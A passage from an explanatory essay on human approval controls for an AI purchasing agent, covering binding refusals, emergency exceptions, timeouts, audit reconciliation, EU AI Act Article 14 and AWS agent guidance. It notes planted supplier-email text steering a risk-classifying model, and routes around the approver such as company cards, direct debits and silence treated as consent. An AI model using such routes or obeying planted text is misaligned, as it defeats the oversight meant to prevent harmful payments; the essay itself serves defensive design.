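Binding refusals also make mistakes last longer. If the officer wrongly refuses one sound bill in ten, those suppliers go unpaid until someone can reverse the refusal. The company therefore needs an appeal route, but only one. Suppose the finance director hears appeals, reads the officer's reasons, and accepts 3% of the harmful bills that reach him and 90% of the sound ones. If requesters appeal every refusal, 12.7% of harmful bills get through, up from 10% without appeals, and 99% of sound bills do, up from 90%. A second appeal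 route would give every refused harmful bill another chance to get through, while correcting very few wrongful refusals.

If refusing requires a written explanation and approving requires only a click, a busy officer has a reason to approve. Asking for a sentence of explanation on large approvals as well would reduce that bias.

### Protecting the approver

The wiretap statute also limits who can put pressure on the judges. The Chief Justice chooses them from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits. They serve for at most seven years and can't serve again, so a judge can't lose reappointment by refusing the government. These rules didn't protect anyone from the warrantless wiretaps that President Bush authorised after 2001, because the government didn't ask the court to approve them.

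In the purchasing company, only the board should be able to dismiss the officer, move her to another job or choose her stand-in. This would rule out the method Nixon used to remove Archibald Cox. Her refusals should also stay in force after she leaves, or removing her would still be a way around them.

Her login needs the same protection. Anyone who can register a new phone in her name can sign approvals as her, so neither the agent nor the requesting department's administrator should be able to register one.

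The drawback is that an incompetent or obstructive officer stays longer. The board may meet only once a month, and its members know less about her work than the finance director does. The board could let its chair suspend her within a day and hand her duties to a stand-in it has already named.

### Designing an exception

Article 5(3) of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires police to get authorisation from a court or an independent authority each time they use live facial recognition or similar systems to identify people in public places. In a justified emergency, they may start without it if they apply within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act, limits this exception to cases where getting authorisation first was "effectively and objectively impossible". Police should use the system no more than necessary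 and explain why they couldn't apply earlier. If the court or authority refuses, they should stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

This is much stricter than the self-defence exception in Syria, where the strike cell judged its own claims. Here someone other than the police rules on the claimed emergency, and the police must delete the results if the claim fails. But deletion can't undo an arrest, and police looking for someone at a football match will have finished long before the 24 hours are up. The recital also leaves the police to specify the safeguards for each urgent use, within limits set by national law.

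An exception for the purchasing company might look like this:

- Conditions: the supplier has said in writing that it will stop deliveries within 24 hours, and neither the officer nor her stand-in has answered for an hour.
- Scope: one bill of up to $20,000, to an account the company has paid before.
- Expiry: the permission ends after one payment or four hours, whichever comes first.
- Notice: the payment service messages the internal auditor the moment a manager invokes the exception.
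- Review: the auditor rules on the claim by the end of the next working day.

A refusal from the officer rules out the exception, because it applies only if she hasn't answered. The agent may suggest the exception, but a manager has to invoke it and put his name to the claim.

A deadline achieves little if nothing happens when the auditor misses it. The company could bar a department from using the exception again until she has ruled on its last claim. With eight departments, at most $160,000 in emergency payments could then be awaiting review at any time. The drawback is that a department with two real emergencies in one day would have to reach the auditor before paying the second supplier.

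### When nobody answers

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that run AI agents, warns against approval steps with no time limit, because the agent stalls whenever reviewers are away. When the time limit passes, the software can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management, or fall back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation.

Whether blocking is right depends on the cost of waiting. Let h be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and D the cost of delay if it is sound. Going ahead without an answer does better on average only when

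(1 − h) · D > h · L

If one in ten large bills is harmful and paying a harmful $14,000 bill loses the full amount, paying is justified only when delay would cost more than about $1,560. A $200 late fee is far below that threshold, but the cost of a halted production line might exceed it.

But h, the share of harmful bills among the unanswered ones, doesn't stay fixed once people learn that silence counts as consent. Someone with a doubtful bill can submit it at three in the morning, when the approver is unlikely to answer. If h rises to 30%, delay has to cost more than $6,000 to justify treating silence as consent. Silence should therefore block payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, with the narrow exception for real emergencies.

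Stopping can be dangerous when an agent controls something that is already running. Suppose an agent manages a cold store and needs approval to change the temperature. If nobody answers, it should keep the current setting, which somebody has already approved, and not switch off the cooling.

The software also has to distinguish an unanswered bill from a refused one. Sending a bill to the officer's stand-in is normal when she hasn't answered, but would bypass her decision if she has refused it.

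### Measures that reveal avoidance

No single figure shows whether people are avoiding the officer, and each of the useful ones has a harmless explanation as well.

| Measure | What a high figure may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that used an exception | False claims of urgency | The ordinary route is too slow for the work |
| Share of refused requests that someone later approved | Requesters look for a lenient approver | Requesters corrected the bills |
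| Share of standing permissions older than, say, 90 days | Nobody checks whether they still make sense | The suppliers rarely change |
| Share of executed actions with no matching approval | An unchecked tool or credential is in use | Somebody kept poor records |

The company should calculate these measures for each department and approver, since the FBI's exigent letters made up a small share of the bureau's requests but were routine in one unit. It should also compare the measures with each other, because if managers get into trouble for using exceptions, they may stop recording them, and the exception rate will fall while unmatched payments rise.

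### A worked reconciliation

Suppose the company's bank and card statements show 1,000 payments above $10,000 in a year. The auditor starts from the statements. If she started from the approvals, she would find a payment for nearly every approval but miss the payments made without approval.

She counts a match only if the account, amount and bill number agree, the officer signed before the payment went out, and the approval had not expired. Each approval can match only one payment. She finds 940 matches. Another 45 payments have a recorded exception, which leaves 15 unexplained, or 1.5% of the 1,000 payments.

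Suppose she looks into the 15. In six, a currency conversion changed the amount by a few dollars. In four, the officer released the payment herself at the bank during an outage and forgot to record it. The other five bypassed her, three on a company card and two by direct debit, which lets a supplier collect money from the account. Nobody had thought of direct debits when listing the routes.

The auditor also needs to check the 45 exceptions, because those payments went out without the officer's approval. If three of the claimed emergencies were false, eight payments in all had neither approval nor a valid excuse.

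The eight payments are 0.8% of the total, but the rate may be higher among harmful bills, because people with a harmful bill have more reason than others to avoid the officer. If 100 of the 1,000 bills were harmful and all eight were among them, then 8% of harmful bills bypassed her, ten times the overall rate. The auditor therefore has to look at what the eight payments were for.

The auditor should also check for approvals without a matching payment. If the officer signed 950 approvals and only 940 match a payment, the auditor needs to confirm that the other ten have expired or been cancelled, because otherwise the agent could still use them.

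### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law requires human oversight of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

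Most of this is supervision rather than an approval requirement, because the system keeps running unless someone intervenes. The article also would not usually apply to the purchasing agent, because paying suppliers is not among those uses.

One paragraph, on remote biometric identification, does require approval. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

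This is a quorum of two with weak separation of duties. Another explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, Recital 73, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. It also says that automatic log entries may be enough to record the separate checks, and that the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay. Both people will probably look at the same two photographs, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

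The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exemption requires legislation, so individual officers can't create one. But it lasts as long as the law does and can remove the second check in fields where a false match may lead to arrest or deportation. For live identification by police, Recital 35 still states that no decision with adverse legal effects should be based solely on the system's output.

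None of Article 14 applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July, partly because technical standards and official guidance were late, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to biometric identification and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore install a face-recognition system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never need the second person. The authorisation rule for live police use is in a different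 part of the Act and has applied since February 2025.

### Amazon's guidance on graded permission

The AWS guidance is voluntary, but it is more specific about when an agent needs approval. Agents may read data without it. A low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

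Fixed rules should decide which level applies, based on the type of action and on signals such as its timing and frequency. AWS warns against leaving this decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because text planted in a supplier's email could cause the model to classify a payment as routine. A model may suggest a level, but the system must check that suggestion against the fixed rules.

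The AWS guidance also permits standing approvals for routine work. Each must name a particular command, resource or set of details, and AWS rules out blanket approvals such as "all payments". Somebody must also be able to inspect and withdraw each approval. Riskier actions either can't have a standing approval or need a person to reconfirm it at set intervals. AWS gives no maximum age for approvals, so a company has to choose one. For the purchasing agent, an approval to pay one landlord $12,000 a month might lapse after six months.

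Article 14 and the AWS guidance both call for oversight in proportion to risk, and both warn that people may accept whatever the machine proposes. Article 14 requires that someone be able to intervene, while the guidance recommends holding riskier actions until someone approves them. The guidance therefore describes the stronger control for most agents that take actions, but it is voluntary.

It calls for companies to log every decision with the reviewer's identity and the times of the request and the answer, which would show if an officer approved forty bills in a minute. But it doesn't require the next reviewer to uphold a refusal, and it allows designs in which the person using the agent is also the approver. In one design, an approval app holds the credential that lets the workflow continue, so anyone who controls the app can supply the approval.

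### Whether strict rules drive work elsewhere

The main objection to these rules is that people will stop using the official route. Effort was a major reason nurses and machine operators bypassed their checks, and every rule here adds more work. If a company demands two signatures, written reasons and a next-day review, its managers may pay suppliers by card to avoid the process.

The usual reply is to drop approval for low-risk actions and focus on the rest. A simple example supports this. Suppose the company receives 800 small bills a month averaging $200 and 200 large ones averaging $20,000, that 1% of each are harmful, and that reading a bill properly takes five minutes. Reading all the small bills would take about 67 hours and prevent at most $1,600 in losses, or $24 an hour. Reading the large ones would take about 17 hours and could prevent $40,000, or $2,400 an hour. Requiring the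 officer to read everything would waste most of her time and give the requesters of those 800 small bills a reason to resent her.

Exempting low-risk actions from approval works only if the company can tell which ones they are. The Meta agent's forum post would have passed as harmless, and so would many of the small bills that make up a large fraud. The company still needs to keep a running total of exempt payments to each supplier and occasionally spot-check exempt actions.

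A quicker procedure also does nothing about people who avoid an approver because they expect her to refuse. Nixon, for example, didn't have Cox dismissed to save time. Protection against such people has to come from binding refusals, secure tenure and control of the money itself. The objection is therefore strongest against rules meant to catch honest mistakes, where the requester wants the same thing as the approver and mostly minds the wait.

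A company can test how far the objection applies to its own staff by introducing a stricter rule in half its departments for three months. If exceptions and unmatched payments rise in those departments but stay level in the others, the rule is pushing work outside the official route, and the company should speed up that route or narrow the rule.
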